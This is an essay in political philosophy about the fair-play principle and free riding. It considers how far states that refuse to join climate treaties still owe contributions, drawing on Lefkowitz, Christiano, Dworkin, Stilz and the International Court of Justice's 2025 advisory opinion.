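Someone who admits to owing a contribution can still ask why it must take the form others have chosen. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses a runner whose neighbours clean the local walkways every Saturday. He refuses to join in but bakes them cakes every week, which they enjoy. This seems fair, and some philosophers conclude that fair play can require people to give something back without requiring them to obey the rules. On this view, Anna might meet her obligation by baking cakes instead of repairing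 the bank.

Klosko accepts such substitutes in some small schemes but rejects them in certain large ones that provide important public goods. People tend to overrate their own efforts and favour arrangements that suit them, so many would give too little while believing they had given enough. There would also be no bank if too many villagers baked. He therefore wants people to settle these disagreements democratically and then follow the rules. His answer depends on their having had a say, and he objects to unfair cases such as when neighbours trim the trees in their area and then tell someone they never consulted to paint the firehouse. If the villagers had excluded Anna from their decisions, she would have a stronger case for offering cakes.

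### Owing a contribution and being forced to make it

Even if Anna owes three days' work on the bank and has no excuse, it does not follow that anyone may force her to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a village that needs a fence against tigers. A villager who refuses to help collect the wood seems to be acting unreasonably, but perhaps the others should just build the fence and treat him with disdain.

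To justify force, the argument must also show that the good is important enough and that people are unlikely to produce it without compulsion. The second point is hard to show if only Anna stays at home, since the other 99 households are maintaining the bank without her. The case is stronger if thirty households stop working and the bank begins to crumble. Even then, the benefit must outweigh the full burden on each person, which now includes living under compulsion as well as doing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who would rather be left alone can also object that the group is using its own standards of reasonable cooperation to justify making her join.

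Another objection comes from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. On its simplest reading, the principle would forbid coercing a free rider who harms nobody. But that reading might also protect some tax evaders, which many people would take as a reason to reject it.

Who may enforce payment is a separate matter. Cullity objects to earlier versions of the principle because, as he reads them, they would let the fishermen make the last man pay. If the fishermen could enforce their own complaint, in fairness everyone else could do the same, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. The fishermen would also be acting unfairly themselves, because they would be claiming a privilege while relying on others to give it up. If a scheme includes compulsion and meets his three conditions, however,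 he allows it to use the methods it prescribes.

This argument against private enforcement holds only where there are police. In a village without them, the alternative might be no enforcement, and letting neighbours collect what others owed could leave most people better off. But Anna's neighbours would then have a reason to demand more days from her than she owed, since each extra day would save them work.

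## Whether fair play applies between states

The villagers who maintain the flood bank can notice one another's work and decide what it is worth to them, but states might be too different from people for fair play to bind them. In *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, Lefkowitz (2011) argues that fair play does bind many states, and that they have a moral duty to obey international law simply because it is law. This claim goes further than saying that states must not commit genocide, which would be wrong even if no law forbade it, or that they are legally bound by treaties they have ratified. Lefkowitz points out that a legal obligation and a moral duty to do what the law requires arise under different conditions.

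Lefkowitz follows Simmons in holding that only those who accept a scheme's benefits owe anything for them. Here the scheme is the international legal order, and a country benefits when other states obey the law, for example by leaving its ambassadors alone and letting its ships cross the high seas. In return, it gives up the chance to do what the law forbids. Lefkowitz weighs these benefits and burdens across the legal order as a whole. A government might see the ban on trading certain narcotics as nothing but a burden, but in his view it still has a duty to obey the ban if it thinks the benefits of the whole body of law outweigh the burdens.

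Simmons denied that fair play could give most citizens a duty to obey the law. He argued that many citizens hardly notice the benefits of government or do not think they are worth the taxes, and that others see these benefits as something they buy from a central authority. Few citizens, in his view, think they benefit from their fellow citizens' sacrifices.

Lefkowitz contends that these objections do not apply between states. There is no world government, so states cannot think they are buying order from one. They make most of the rules themselves and respond to one another's breaches, so a government can see whose restraint it benefits from. He suggests that this "horizontal" structure, which lawyers often lament, may be a moral advantage. States also have officials whose job is to work out a treaty's burdens and benefits. A state can formally refuse a treaty, or object to a customary rule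 while it forms, so it cannot easily complain that others forced the rules on it.

Some commentators told Lefkowitz that international affairs involve as much coercion as cooperation. He replied that coercion can help his case when states use it to enforce the law, because it assures those who cooperate that others will not take advantage of them. This is a good answer about enforcement, but it is less convincing about coercion that shapes the rules, as in the harsher reading of how developing countries came to accept TRIPS.

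States are also not equally free to refuse. Lefkowitz concedes that some lack the staff to follow every emerging rule or to keep objecting to it. *Withdrawing from International Custom* quotes an expert committee of the International Law Association, which found fairly wide agreement that a state cannot become a persistent objector to a rule that matured before the state existed. Most of today's states became independent after 1945, so they inherited many customary rules they had no chance to oppose. If a former colony regards those rules as imposed on it, by Simmons's test it has not accepted their benefits. Lefkowitz's argument is therefore weaker for such states than for the older powers that did most to make the rules.

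Lefkowitz's own position has also changed. In *Philosophy and International Law* (2020), he considered fair play as one of four possible grounds for international law's legitimacy. By 2023, he was basing the duty to obey on whether obedience helps states achieve justice.

### When a state has accepted nothing

On Lefkowitz's 2011 account, a state that sincerely thinks the benefits are not worth the burden owes nothing for them, even if its judgment is nearly inexplicable. Such a state exploits no one, because it would be willing to let the scheme collapse. He thinks autonomous agents are morally free to act on many bad judgments, including some that ruin arrangements from which everyone gains. If a government's stated estimate looks deeply unreasonable, we may suspect that it is lying to take advantage of others, and he acknowledges that this raises the question of who has to prove what.

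A state's beliefs are hard to identify because its officials may disagree and a new government may reject its predecessor's view. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, and the Bush administration rejected it in 2001. If acceptance depends on what the current government believes, the United States could have owed a contribution in 2000 and nothing in 2002, even though other countries' cuts benefited it equally in both years. Lefkowitz notes that lawyers face a similar difficulty with customary international law, where they must decide whether states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

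Another difficulty is that whether a state gains from a regime can depend on the baseline used. In the ten-state game, a lone holdout would be better off as a member than with no regime at all, but worse off than it is now. Lefkowitz says the choice of baseline does not matter, because acceptance requires only that the state believe it gains. But a government that used its present position as the baseline could honestly say that joining would leave it worse off, and so could every successful free rider. To keep the principle useful, its defenders have to rule out this baseline and ask whether the state would rather have the regime and contribute its share than have no regime. Simmons's own test comes close to this.

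Unjust terms also create no fair-play duty. A member of the Mafia cannot acquire a fair-play obligation to commit murder just because it is his turn, and Lefkowitz concludes that even a legitimate state has no such obligation to comply with a clearly unjust treaty it has validly ratified. If the harsher reading of TRIPS is right, a poor country could be legally bound to protect foreign patents but have no duty of fairness to do so. Many disputes will be less clear, because a treaty can leave every country better off and still divide the gains unfairly. In *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty* (2023), Lefkowitz responds to the objection that poor states would reject a climate treaty requiring them to make side payments to rich ones, because it would ignore or worsen the injustice they already suffer. A poor state that rejected such a treaty could say that it was refusing the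 terms and would gladly do its share under better ones.

Lefkowitz makes one exception: even a sincere but mistaken refusal is wrong if failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights. But this duty comes from those rights rather than from fair play, since it would exist even if the refuser received no benefit.

### The right to refuse is part of the scheme

Even a state that has accepted the benefits of international law may owe nothing under a particular treaty it has declined to join. Under Hart's principle, beneficiaries must obey the rules that others have obeyed, and among states these include the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state that lawfully stays out of a climate agreement has followed these rules as fully as the states that joined. It has also respected other states' freedom to refuse agreements that it wanted.

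Suppose a sports club lets its members decide whether to pay into a fund for new tennis courts. Maria pays her subscription and follows the club rules but declines to join the fund. The other members cannot accuse her of breaking the club's agreement, because it left the choice to her. If she then plays on the new courts every evening, they may have a separate complaint that she is using the courts without helping the others pay for them.

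Complaints against a holdout likewise depend on which scheme its critics mean. It could be the international legal order, the treaty the holdout refused to join, or an informal practice of restraint without a treaty.

If they mean the legal order, the holdout owes obedience to the law that already binds it. For example, a party to the Montreal Protocol that loses a vote on a faster phase-out has a legal duty to follow the new timetable, and on Lefkowitz's account it may have a moral duty as well. The same could be true of a UN member that dislikes Resolution 1373. But a state that has not joined a treaty usually has no legal duty under it, and so no moral duty of this kind either. If the treaty's members tried to impose its terms anyway, they would themselves be breaking the rules of the larger legal order.

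Abolishing the consent rule would not solve this problem for someone who relies on Lefkowitz. His answer to Simmons depends partly on states being able to refuse new obligations, which is why he can describe international law as "essentially voluntarist". If a majority could bind every state to anything, a small state would be in much the same position as Simmons's citizens, who live under rules they cannot decline. It could then say that the benefits were forced on it, and the fair-play duty to obey would lose much of its support. Lefkowitz's argument can explain why states should keep their existing legal obligations, but it is a poor basis for imposing new ones without their consent.

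### What an outsider owes under a single treaty

A treaty's members can also complain on their own behalf, as the people who paid for the tennis courts might. Their case is clearest when the treaty's benefits are excludable, meaning that members can keep outsiders from getting them. Suppose twenty countries pay for satellites that track storms and share the forecasts among themselves. A country that refused to join persuades an official in one of them to pass the forecasts on. Under Article 34 it has no legal duty to the members, but Lefkowitz argues that a state which tries to get a treaty's excludable benefits may acquire a moral obligation to follow the treaty's terms, even if it does not think those benefits worth the limits on its freedom.

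This resembles Simmons's case of Jones, who refused to help with the well and then took water from it. The country made an effort to get the forecasts and could have done without them. It could avoid further obligations by no longer taking them.

A country outside a treaty that protects the ozone layer gets the benefit without trying to. If fair play binds only those who accept a benefit, the country owes something only if it knows what the members are doing and would rather bear its share than lose the protection. Versions of the principle without an acceptance condition, such as Klosko's, could require it to contribute even if it does not meet those conditions. Neither view gives the members a reason to insist on ratification, since a country can give up the same chemicals under its own laws. Joining might also mean accepting inspections, reporting rules and a court's jurisdiction. The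 members can demand these on grounds of fairness only as far as the common effort needs them, for example if there is no other way to check that the country has given up the chemicals.

### Restraint without a treaty

States sometimes restrain themselves without making a treaty. In April 2022 the United States announced that it would stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which scatter debris through orbits that other countries' satellites use. More than thirty countries later made the same commitment. Because these states do not present the commitment as law, a holdout cannot answer a moral complaint just by saying that it never ratified anything.

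But its members have to show that they are sacrificing something. Most of the countries that gave up these tests had no missile to test, so they gave up little. The United States gave up more, but it had already destroyed one of its own satellites in 2008. A country that has never carried out such a test could accept that debris is a problem and still ask why it should forgo something the United States has already done.

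The ten-state game shows when a duty to join such a practice could begin. If only two states restrain themselves, a third that joined them would end up 0.5 worse off than if nobody had acted, so it can truthfully object that it would rather have no practice than do a full share. If three states were already restraining themselves, a fourth that joined would end up 0.5 better off than if nobody had acted, and would lose this excuse. Fair play therefore gives the first states to act little claim to similar restraint from the others.

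The two states that restrain themselves might have a better claim to money from the others than to restraint from them. Their restraint costs them 7 in total and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 2. If all ten shared the cost equally, each would pay 0.7 and come out 1.3 ahead. A state could therefore owe a payment before it owed any restraint of its own.

Armstrong (2016), in *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection*, defends this kind of payment. Ecuador has nearly 900 million barrels of oil under the Yasuni National Park, a rainforest that also stores carbon. In 2010 its government offered to leave an oil field there untouched if foreign governments, charities and individuals contributed 3.6 billion dollars by 2023. By August 2013 the fund had received only 13 million dollars in deposits, and Ecuador ended the scheme. Armstrong argues that when a country protects a forest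 that absorbs everyone's carbon dioxide, fairness requires outsiders to share the cost, including the income the country gives up, even if it did not set out to benefit anyone else.

Armstrong separates duties to obey from duties to share costs and argues that duties to share costs can cross borders even if duties to obey cannot. His argument therefore does not depend on states having a duty to obey international law. In his main example, two countries fish in the same lake. A geyser on one side starts to release methane that will kill all the fish, and the country on that side pays for a concrete cap. The other country refuses to contribute because it knows that its neighbour will go ahead anyway. Armstrong calls this unjust, and he thinks it is worse if fishing by both countries disturbed the geyser and more fishing makes the cap more expensive. In that case, the second country also raises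 the cost that it refuses to share.

Armstrong contrasts this with goods that cost no more to supply when another person enjoys them. Forests can absorb only so much carbon dioxide, and countries use that capacity unequally, so he finds the fairness argument easier to make about forests. The same reasoning applies to a holdout from a climate agreement. If ten countries aim to keep their total emissions below a fixed limit and one emits five million tonnes more than its share, the other nine together have to cut another five million tonnes or miss the target.

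The principle identifies who should contribute, but Armstrong does not think it fully settles how much. He would allow other principles to reduce a poor contributor's share, or cancel it if paying would cause severe poverty. The principle also fits a good that somebody is already supplying better than an offer to supply one. Some people called Ecuador's offer hostage-taking, because it promised protection only if the money came. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop extracting the oil anyway. Once a country protects its forest without waiting for payment, the charge is no longer convincing, but the country has also given up its means of making others pay.

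An informal practice can also become customary law. The legal theorist Emmanuel Voyiakis uses fair play to explain some customary rules. Diplomatic immunity is a natural candidate. A government whose ambassadors work safely abroad depends on other governments not arresting them, so it would be unfair for it to arrest theirs, even if it had never agreed to the rule. Fair play explains the prohibition of genocide less well, because that prohibition does not depend on what other states do in return.

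Persistent objectors also have a weaker defence under fair play than under the law. Suppose most coastal states close a spawning ground to fishing, but one state objects from the start and keeps fishing there. The law may exempt it from the new rule. But if it catches more fish because the others hold back, and would rather stop fishing there than see the closure collapse, its early objection does not make its conduct fair. It would have a much better case if it also gave up the extra fish.

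### Governments and their citizens

Vanderheiden (2016), in *Climate Change and Free Riding*, modifies Hart's principle so that people who enjoy a stable climate but refuse to bear their share of maintaining it can count as free riders. He writes about individuals, and his argument cannot simply be transferred to governments. He prefers to treat climate change as a collective action problem because one person's emissions are hard to connect to any bad outcome. This reason is weaker for a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions, enough to make a measurable difference alone. The free-riding charge therefore matters more for small countries whose own emissions change little than for large emitters, which critics can fault for the harm they do.

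Some writers doubt that states can have moral obligations. Eric Posner, a law professor, raised this doubt in *Do States Have a Moral Obligation to Obey International Law?* (2003). A state has no conscience and cannot feel shame. Lefkowitz also warns that legal personality does not obviously make a state a moral person.

One answer is that a state can recognise reasons and act on them through its institutions. A cabinet can read a report on what other countries have given up, discuss whether its own policy is fair, and change it. This may be enough to make the state responsible even if it has no feelings. Another answer is that the state's duty is shorthand for what its people owe together and must provide through their government. Lefkowitz defends an account of this kind for political self-determination, tracing a group's rights back to its individual members. Someone who rejects both answers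 will also find it hard to explain why a state itself has a moral right to refuse a treaty.

If citizens pay for what their government owes, some will pay for a decision they opposed. Suppose a government wins an election with 52 per cent of the vote, refuses to join a climate agreement and must later pay its share. The 48 per cent who voted against the government will also pay, as will people who were children at the time. They did not refuse to contribute, and some may have campaigned for the agreement.

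Part of the answer is that the government's opponents benefited too. Other countries' cuts protect them as much as the government's supporters, and both groups may have paid lower taxes or energy prices because their country did nothing. If the bill is no larger than their share under the agreement would have been, they are only paying late for something they received. This does not justify an extra penalty, which would punish the opponents for somebody else's choice. In a democracy, citizens who lost a fair vote arguably also share responsibility for the result, much as they share the public debt.

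People who live under a dictatorship had no such vote. Lefkowitz claims only that "many existing states" have a fair-play duty to obey international law, and he treats the debts of illegitimate states separately. A people that later gains a legitimate government may still have other moral or prudential reasons to repay the old regime's debts. They could likewise have reasons to make up for a dictator's refusal to contribute to a public good, but what they pay should then depend on what they gained and can afford.

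How other states collect from a state that refuses to join also affects who pays within it. If its government pays from general taxation, it can tax its richest citizens more and exempt its poorest. A tariff on the country's steel puts much of the cost on steelworkers, whether or not they supported the refusal.

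## Duties to cooperate that do not depend on benefits received

Fair play binds a state only if it benefits from what other states do. A duty to cooperate rests on an aim that states must pursue, morally or legally, so refusal is wrong even for a state that gains nothing. Similarly, Boris might have to help with the flood bank even if his own house stood on a hill. The duty could therefore apply to a state whose refusal destroys a weakest-link good, even though that state has no benefit to repay.

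To compare the versions of this idea, suppose 140 countries with most of the world's people conclude a treaty that caps each member's emissions. Northland, a rich, cold country, refuses to join and does nothing to cut its emissions. Its government accepts the science but expects warming to lengthen the growing season and free its ports of ice. Since Northland would rather have no climate treaty, it is not a free rider, and the members have no fair-play claim against it. Its emissions still contribute to coastal flooding in other countries.

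### Christiano's limits on refusal

One version keeps the consent rule but limits the reasons for which a state may refuse. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, lists five aims that he considers morally mandatory for the international community: peace and security, protection from the worst human rights violations, avoiding global environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and a decent system of trade and finance. He notes that the vast majority of states have endorsed each aim and that states must cooperate to achieve them.

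Christiano, a political philosopher, still wants states to be able to refuse. They remain the institutions that best hold power accountable to the people living under it, and he fears that a world majority able to overrule them would damage that accountability. How to reach the five aims is also very uncertain. People reasonably disagree about how to end poverty, for example, so it helps if states can try different approaches. He therefore gives each state a "qualified immunity". Others may not impose an obligation on a state that refuses in good faith, for a reason that reasonable people could accept or reject. The reason need not be correct, but the state must propose a feasible alternative.

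A state loses this immunity if its grounds for refusing are irrational, unscrupulous or self-defeating. Denying that humans cause climate change is irrational on his account, because nearly all well-informed scientists regard the denial as mistaken. It is unscrupulous to refuse in order to free ride, or just to avoid any burden. His example of a self-defeating refusal is a group that adopts its own rules of the road, which might be better if everybody followed them but cause havoc if only some people do. Once a state loses its immunity, others may pressure it to join, or perhaps even coerce it, as far as this is proportionate and prudent.

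Northland loses its immunity because it will not bear any burden. It would have a much better case if it argued that caps encourage cheating and proposed a common carbon tax that would cut emissions just as much. Requiring an alternative is a useful test of good faith because any government can find a respectable objection to a treaty, but a workable plan takes more effort and commits the government to bearing some of the burden itself.

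Christiano leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable, so a regime's members could end up judging their own case. He also thinks agreements must be negotiated fairly to be legitimate, and he admits that the wealth gap between countries makes fully fair negotiations impossible for now. A poor country that rejects a treaty drafted mainly by rich ones could cite this in its defence, but Northland could not.

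The philosopher David Álvarez also objected that democracies favour their own citizens and so tend to refuse agreements that mainly help foreigners. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have failed badly on aid, farm subsidies and emissions. But he doubts that the bias is inherent, because citizens already care about distant strangers within their own country and could come to care about people abroad.

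### Dworkin's principle of salience

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends a much stronger duty in his 2011 lecture *A New Philosophy for International Law* (a longer article with the same title appeared in 2013). He argues that a government's moral right to govern depends partly on the international system that gives it territory and protects it from interference. In his view, that system is seriously defective because it lets governments terrorise their own citizens, stops other states from coming to the rescue, and makes it nearly impossible to coordinate on problems such as climate change or bank regulation. Every state therefore has a duty to mitigate these defects to protect its own right to govern, whether or not it would benefit from a particular treaty.

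Since many different reforms would help, this duty does not tell a state which one to adopt. Dworkin answers with a principle of salience, which directs states to the rule or practice that has already become prominent. Under this principle, when "a significant number of states, encompassing a significant population", have developed an agreed code of practice, by treaty or otherwise, other states have at least a prima facie duty to subscribe to it, provided that wider adoption would improve the legitimacy of both the subscribing state and the international order. The philosopher John Tasioulas quotes this wording from the 2013 article in his 2021 critique, *'Fantasy Upon Fantasy'*, and takes "prima facie" to mean that the duty is real but that stronger considerations can defeat it.

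On this principle, Northland should join the treaty. The treaty's 140 members are home to most of the world's people, and its wider adoption would help repair one of the defects Dworkin names. Northland's hope of better harvests is irrelevant, because the duty comes from its claim to govern, not its interests.

Dworkin also suggested a procedure for imposing a climate regime on every state. The UN General Assembly would declare that such a regime could bind all nations once it had four majorities: most votes in the Assembly, votes from countries with most of the world's people, most members of the Security Council, and most of the Council's permanent members. If every state voted, that would take 97 of the 193 UN members, eight of the fifteen Council members and three of the five permanent ones. The regime could therefore bind China and the United States even if both voted against it. Dworkin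 expected few nations to accept his theory, but he thought scholars should have one ready in case climate change made governments want stronger international law.

Christiano's reasons for keeping consent count against the principle of salience. If nobody is sure how best to reach an aim, letting states experiment has value, and a duty to join the first popular code could end the experiment early. The principle also gives no clear answer if two codes become popular. If 80 countries had adopted caps and another 60 had adopted a carbon tax, Northland could point to a significant number of states that had adopted either policy.

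Tasioulas has several objections of his own. The principle leaves open how large an improvement must be to justify the burden on the state that joins. It could require states to join a code that helps a little, even if another code would have helped far more with no extra burden, and even if the states that chose the worse one did so from bad motives. It also seems to ignore differences in wealth and past conduct. Suppose the 140 members had agreed that every country must cut its emissions by 30 per cent. A poor country that has emitted very little would then appear to have the same duty to join as Northland.

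In *A Reply to a Reply*, Dan Svantesson defends Dworkin against another critic. He concedes at most that Dworkin did not fully explain how a state should balance the aims of international law against one another, and notes that Dworkin wanted states to interpret those aims together. This is a reasonable reply about conflicts between aims, but Svantesson doesn't explain how much a state must give up for any of them.

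A deeper problem is that Dworkin identifies international law by asking what an imagined world court with power over every state should enforce. States sign agreements knowing that no such court exists. Tasioulas thinks it almost certain that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom would have supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights if such a court could have enforced it. It is therefore odd to treat their support as the basis of an enforceable duty. He adds that an account without consent fits custom better than treaties, where the consent rule still holds.

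### Stilz's conditions for a climate authority

In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, the political philosopher Stilz (2024) asks what would make a future climate institution legitimate. In her view, a legitimate institution is morally permitted to make rules and impose significant penalties for breaking them, and others have a duty not to interfere with its work. She leaves open whether states always have a duty to obey it. She therefore tells us more about what an institution may do to Northland than about what Northland owes.

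She argues that a climate authority is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

- The world needs it to define and enforce cooperation that is morally mandatory because it secures equal self-determination for individuals and peoples.
- Its rules are at least minimally just.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has authorised it.
- Its powers are limited, so that each people can still organise its institutions according to its own priorities.

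The first condition rests on the harm that emissions do to other peoples, some of whom could lose the land they live on. Stilz concludes that a rich country's high emissions are not purely its own affair. But the duty to avoid this harm is too vague to guide action. States can reasonably disagree about whether to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees, whether countries that emitted more in the past should now do more, and which countries are poor enough to be exempt.

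Christiano treats such disagreement as a reason to let a state stay out if it has a serious alternative, whereas Stilz thinks it is a reason to create a common authority, because otherwise every state would decide its own share or the most powerful states would decide for everyone.

That is why Stilz objects to a small climate club of great powers, such as the United States, the European Union and China, that writes the rules and penalises everybody else. Even if the club solved the climate problem, the peoples it excluded could complain that they had no say, as the subjects of a benevolent dictator could. Northland could make this complaint against a club of three, but it would be much less convincing against a treaty that 140 countries had negotiated in a process open to all.

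An unreasonable refusal does not make the authority illegitimate. Stilz's example is President George H. W. Bush's 1992 statement that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation", which she reads as a refusal even to acknowledge the costs to others. A poor country with no renewable alternative may reasonably insist on coal, unless other countries are offering to help it build one. A mining community may also reasonably refuse to give up its livelihood without compensation, unless it is offered retraining.

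Northland is rich and has given no justification to the people it harms. If the authority met the four conditions, Stilz would allow it to coerce Northland into complying. She would also require special channels for Northland's citizens to express their opinions, since their government's refusal should not deprive them of a say. She sets aside whether states could create such an authority under present conditions.

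### Duties that the law already contains

In *Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that international law already requires states to act together on some matters, so states are not always free to choose whether to take part in multilateral arrangements. If this argument is right and climate change is one of these matters, Northland must work with other states on it, but it does not follow that Northland must sign the treaty the others have drafted.

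The International Court of Justice took a similar position in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. All fifteen judges supported the opinion, which is not legally binding but carries considerable weight, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court rejected an argument from some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties take precedence in defining states' obligations. If that argument had succeeded, a state could have escaped most of its climate duties by leaving the treaties or never joining them.

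The Court found two relevant duties in customary law. One is to prevent significant harm to the environment. A 1941 arbitration between the United States and Canada, over smelter fumes that crossed the border, recognised an early form of this duty. In paragraph 134, the Court applied it to the climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct cross-border damage. Under paragraphs 276 to 279, the duty holds even though the harm comes from all countries' emissions together and one state's share may be hard to identify.

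The duty of prevention requires due diligence. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it need not succeed. The standard for the climate is "stringent" (paragraph 138), and states with greater resources must do more (paragraphs 290 to 292). A rich country with modern technology, like Northland, would have to do far more than a poor one.

The other customary duty is to cooperate in protecting the environment, which is "not a matter of choice for States" (paragraph 308). It is linked to prevention because states acting without coordination may achieve very little (paragraph 141). Paragraph 304 matters most for holdouts. Under it, "States are not required to conclude treaties", but they must make good-faith efforts towards appropriate forms of collective action. They must also work together on concrete targets for cutting emissions or on a method for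 deciding each state's contribution (paragraph 305). States have some choice of means, but they may not use it as an excuse for failing to cooperate, or claim that whatever they do is voluntary and exempt from scrutiny (paragraph 306).

### What outsiders have to show

The International Court of Justice said in paragraph 315 that states outside the climate treaties have the same customary duties as other states. A non-party that cooperates with the treaty parties in a way equivalent to membership may, "in certain instances", count as fulfilling those duties. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to customary law.

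Members of the climate treaties can more easily show that they meet their customary duties. Under paragraph 314, full compliance with the treaties in good faith suggests that a state substantially complies with those duties, although it does not settle the matter. A state that joined a treaty and then ignored it would not have this advantage.

Under *Lotus*, a holdout's critics had to find a rule it was breaking. On climate, the Court has identified the rules, so an outsider that does not cooperate has to show that it is following them. Northland would have to show that its policies amount to its best efforts, and it has no such policies. But it could fix this without ratifying anything, for example by making comparable cuts under its own laws, reporting them, and working with other countries on targets. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules make a similar allowance for outsiders that comply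 without joining.

These paragraphs matter in practice now because the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It is hard to see how a state could now claim to be a persistent objector to the whole duty of prevention, which is decades old and which participants in the case generally accepted (paragraph 132). But a government might still say that it had always denied that the duty extends to the climate.

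The opinion could also change what other states may do to a holdout, because countermeasures require a breach of international law. A state that fails to take reasonable steps against climate harm breaches customary law whatever treaties it has joined. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe these obligations to the international community as a whole, so even a country that has not suffered special damage can object to a breach. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the consequences can include stopping the wrongful conduct, guaranteeing not to repeat it, and paying reparations to injured states.

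Enforcement still faces obstacles. Lawyers dispute how far states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures, and Northland may not have accepted any court's jurisdiction. Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025), by a lawyer who took part in the case for a conservation organisation, has a title that presents the advisory opinion as a victory for the countries most at risk. Those countries did win on the main legal principles, but the victory will help them less if the largest emitters disregard the opinion because it is only advisory.

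### Two kinds of refusal

Under all of these accounts, Northland must do something. The accounts differ more if it rejects the treaty but makes equal cuts through a carbon tax, reports the results and invites other countries to adopt the same system.

| Account | Northland refuses to bear any burden | Northland makes equal cuts through its own carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Others may pressure it to join | It may stay out if its plan is feasible |
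| Dworkin | It has a prima facie duty to join | It may still have that duty |
| Stilz | A legitimate authority may penalise it | The authority may still hold it to the common rules |
| Criddle and Fox-Decent | It may not go its own way on a matter that requires joint action | It may be doing enough if it works with the others in good faith |
| International Court of Justice | It probably breaches both customary duties | It may fulfil both without joining |

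It is unclear how Dworkin would judge the carbon tax, because he requires that wider adoption of the code improve the international order. If Northland is already making equal cuts, its membership might add little. It could add more if Northland's example was encouraging other countries to leave the treaty and design weaker systems.

### Whose share, and under which treaty?

A duty to pursue an aim does not determine which treaty states should adopt or how they should divide the burden, which is a difficulty for all these accounts. Suppose Northland and its neighbour Eastland must together cut 100 million tonnes of emissions a year. Dividing the cuts by past emissions would assign 70 million tonnes to Northland and 30 million to Eastland, while dividing them by wealth would assign 40 million to Northland and 60 million to Eastland. Both methods have reasonable defenders, and the duty to prevent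 a climate disaster does not determine which one to use. If a treaty uses past emissions, its members need a further reason to demand that Northland cut 70 million tonnes.

Dworkin would consider how many states have adopted the treaty, and Stilz would consider whether a representative body chose its terms. Christiano would let Northland refuse if it had a reasonable objection and a workable alternative. The International Court of Justice requires a climate policy based on an equitable distribution of burdens, taking account of each state's responsibility and capabilities. These criteria rule out some ways of dividing the burdens but do not determine each state's exact share.

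Even so, disagreement about the right share does not excuse a state from acting at all. Northland owes cuts of at least 40 million tonnes under either method, so it should make those cuts while it argues about the other 30 million. This reasoning is less useful for very poor countries, since some reasonable methods would assign them no cuts.

It also leaves some of the required cuts unmade. If each country cuts only what it owes under the method that suits it best, Northland cuts 40 million tonnes and Eastland 30 million. Both have acted on a principle that reasonable people defend, yet together they fall 30 million tonnes short. To close the gap, at least one of them has to do more than it thinks it owes, or someone else has to make the remaining cuts.

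## Sovereignty-based replies and the answers to them

Northland and Eastland preferred different divisions of the cuts, each for a respectable reason, and neither had a right to decide for the other. Defenders of sovereignty think that most disputes between states are like this, and that the right response is to require every state's consent. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that a holdout has no legal duty to follow a regime's rules. Others would show only that the members may not force it to comply, or that it can reasonably ask for better terms before it joins.

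A more sympathetic holdout than Northland makes a better test. Suppose Southland, a democracy of four million people, takes part in negotiating the 140-member climate treaty and then rejects it in a referendum by 55 per cent to 45.

### Consent as the source of legitimacy

Legal theorists no longer think that a country's laws bind its citizens because the citizens consented to them. Besson notes in her introduction to *Consenting to International Law* (2023), a collection she edited, that theorists have long treated consent as peripheral to lawmaking within a state, even though contracts depend on it. Hardly anyone has agreed to their country's laws, and emigrating is too hard for staying to count as agreement.

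States are in a different position because there are about two hundred of them, they have officials to read a treaty and procedures for ratifying it, and they can usually stay out without great hardship. According to Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, even the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, who rejects consent as the basis of a duty to obey, accepts that actual consent is more plausible between states than within them.

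Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, bases his defence of consent on such differences. He draws on John Locke's theory of the social contract, in which free people create political authority by agreeing to it, and argues that actual consent is a possible and appropriate way to legitimate much of international law. He accepts that states may enforce narrowly defined peremptory norms without consent. He also acknowledges that his general view may now be a minority one.

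Lister extends the argument to courts. According to Pavel (2025) in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, Lister thinks the jurisdiction of international courts should mostly depend on consent, because they cannot be effective without it. He would delay any withdrawal from a court's jurisdiction by at least six months to a year, so that a state could not leave just before breaking a rule. Canada would have violated this requirement when it narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction two days before adopting its fisheries law. Pavel replies that governments can plan their violations further ahead.

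On Lister's view, Southland has no legal duty under the climate treaty. This view, which Article 34 of the Vienna Convention supports, is a good answer to the claim that 140 states can create such a duty for another state just by agreeing among themselves. But Locke also held that people have some duties before any government exists, including a duty not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. If states are in a similar position, Southland must avoid flooding other countries whether or not it signs a treaty.

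Some philosophers doubt that consent can justify law at all. *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) takes up the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's point that people can consent to do wrong. If two states agree to dump toxic waste in a third country's river, their agreement gives neither a good moral reason to do it. Consent therefore cannot be what makes a law worth obeying, because the law must also pass some independent test.

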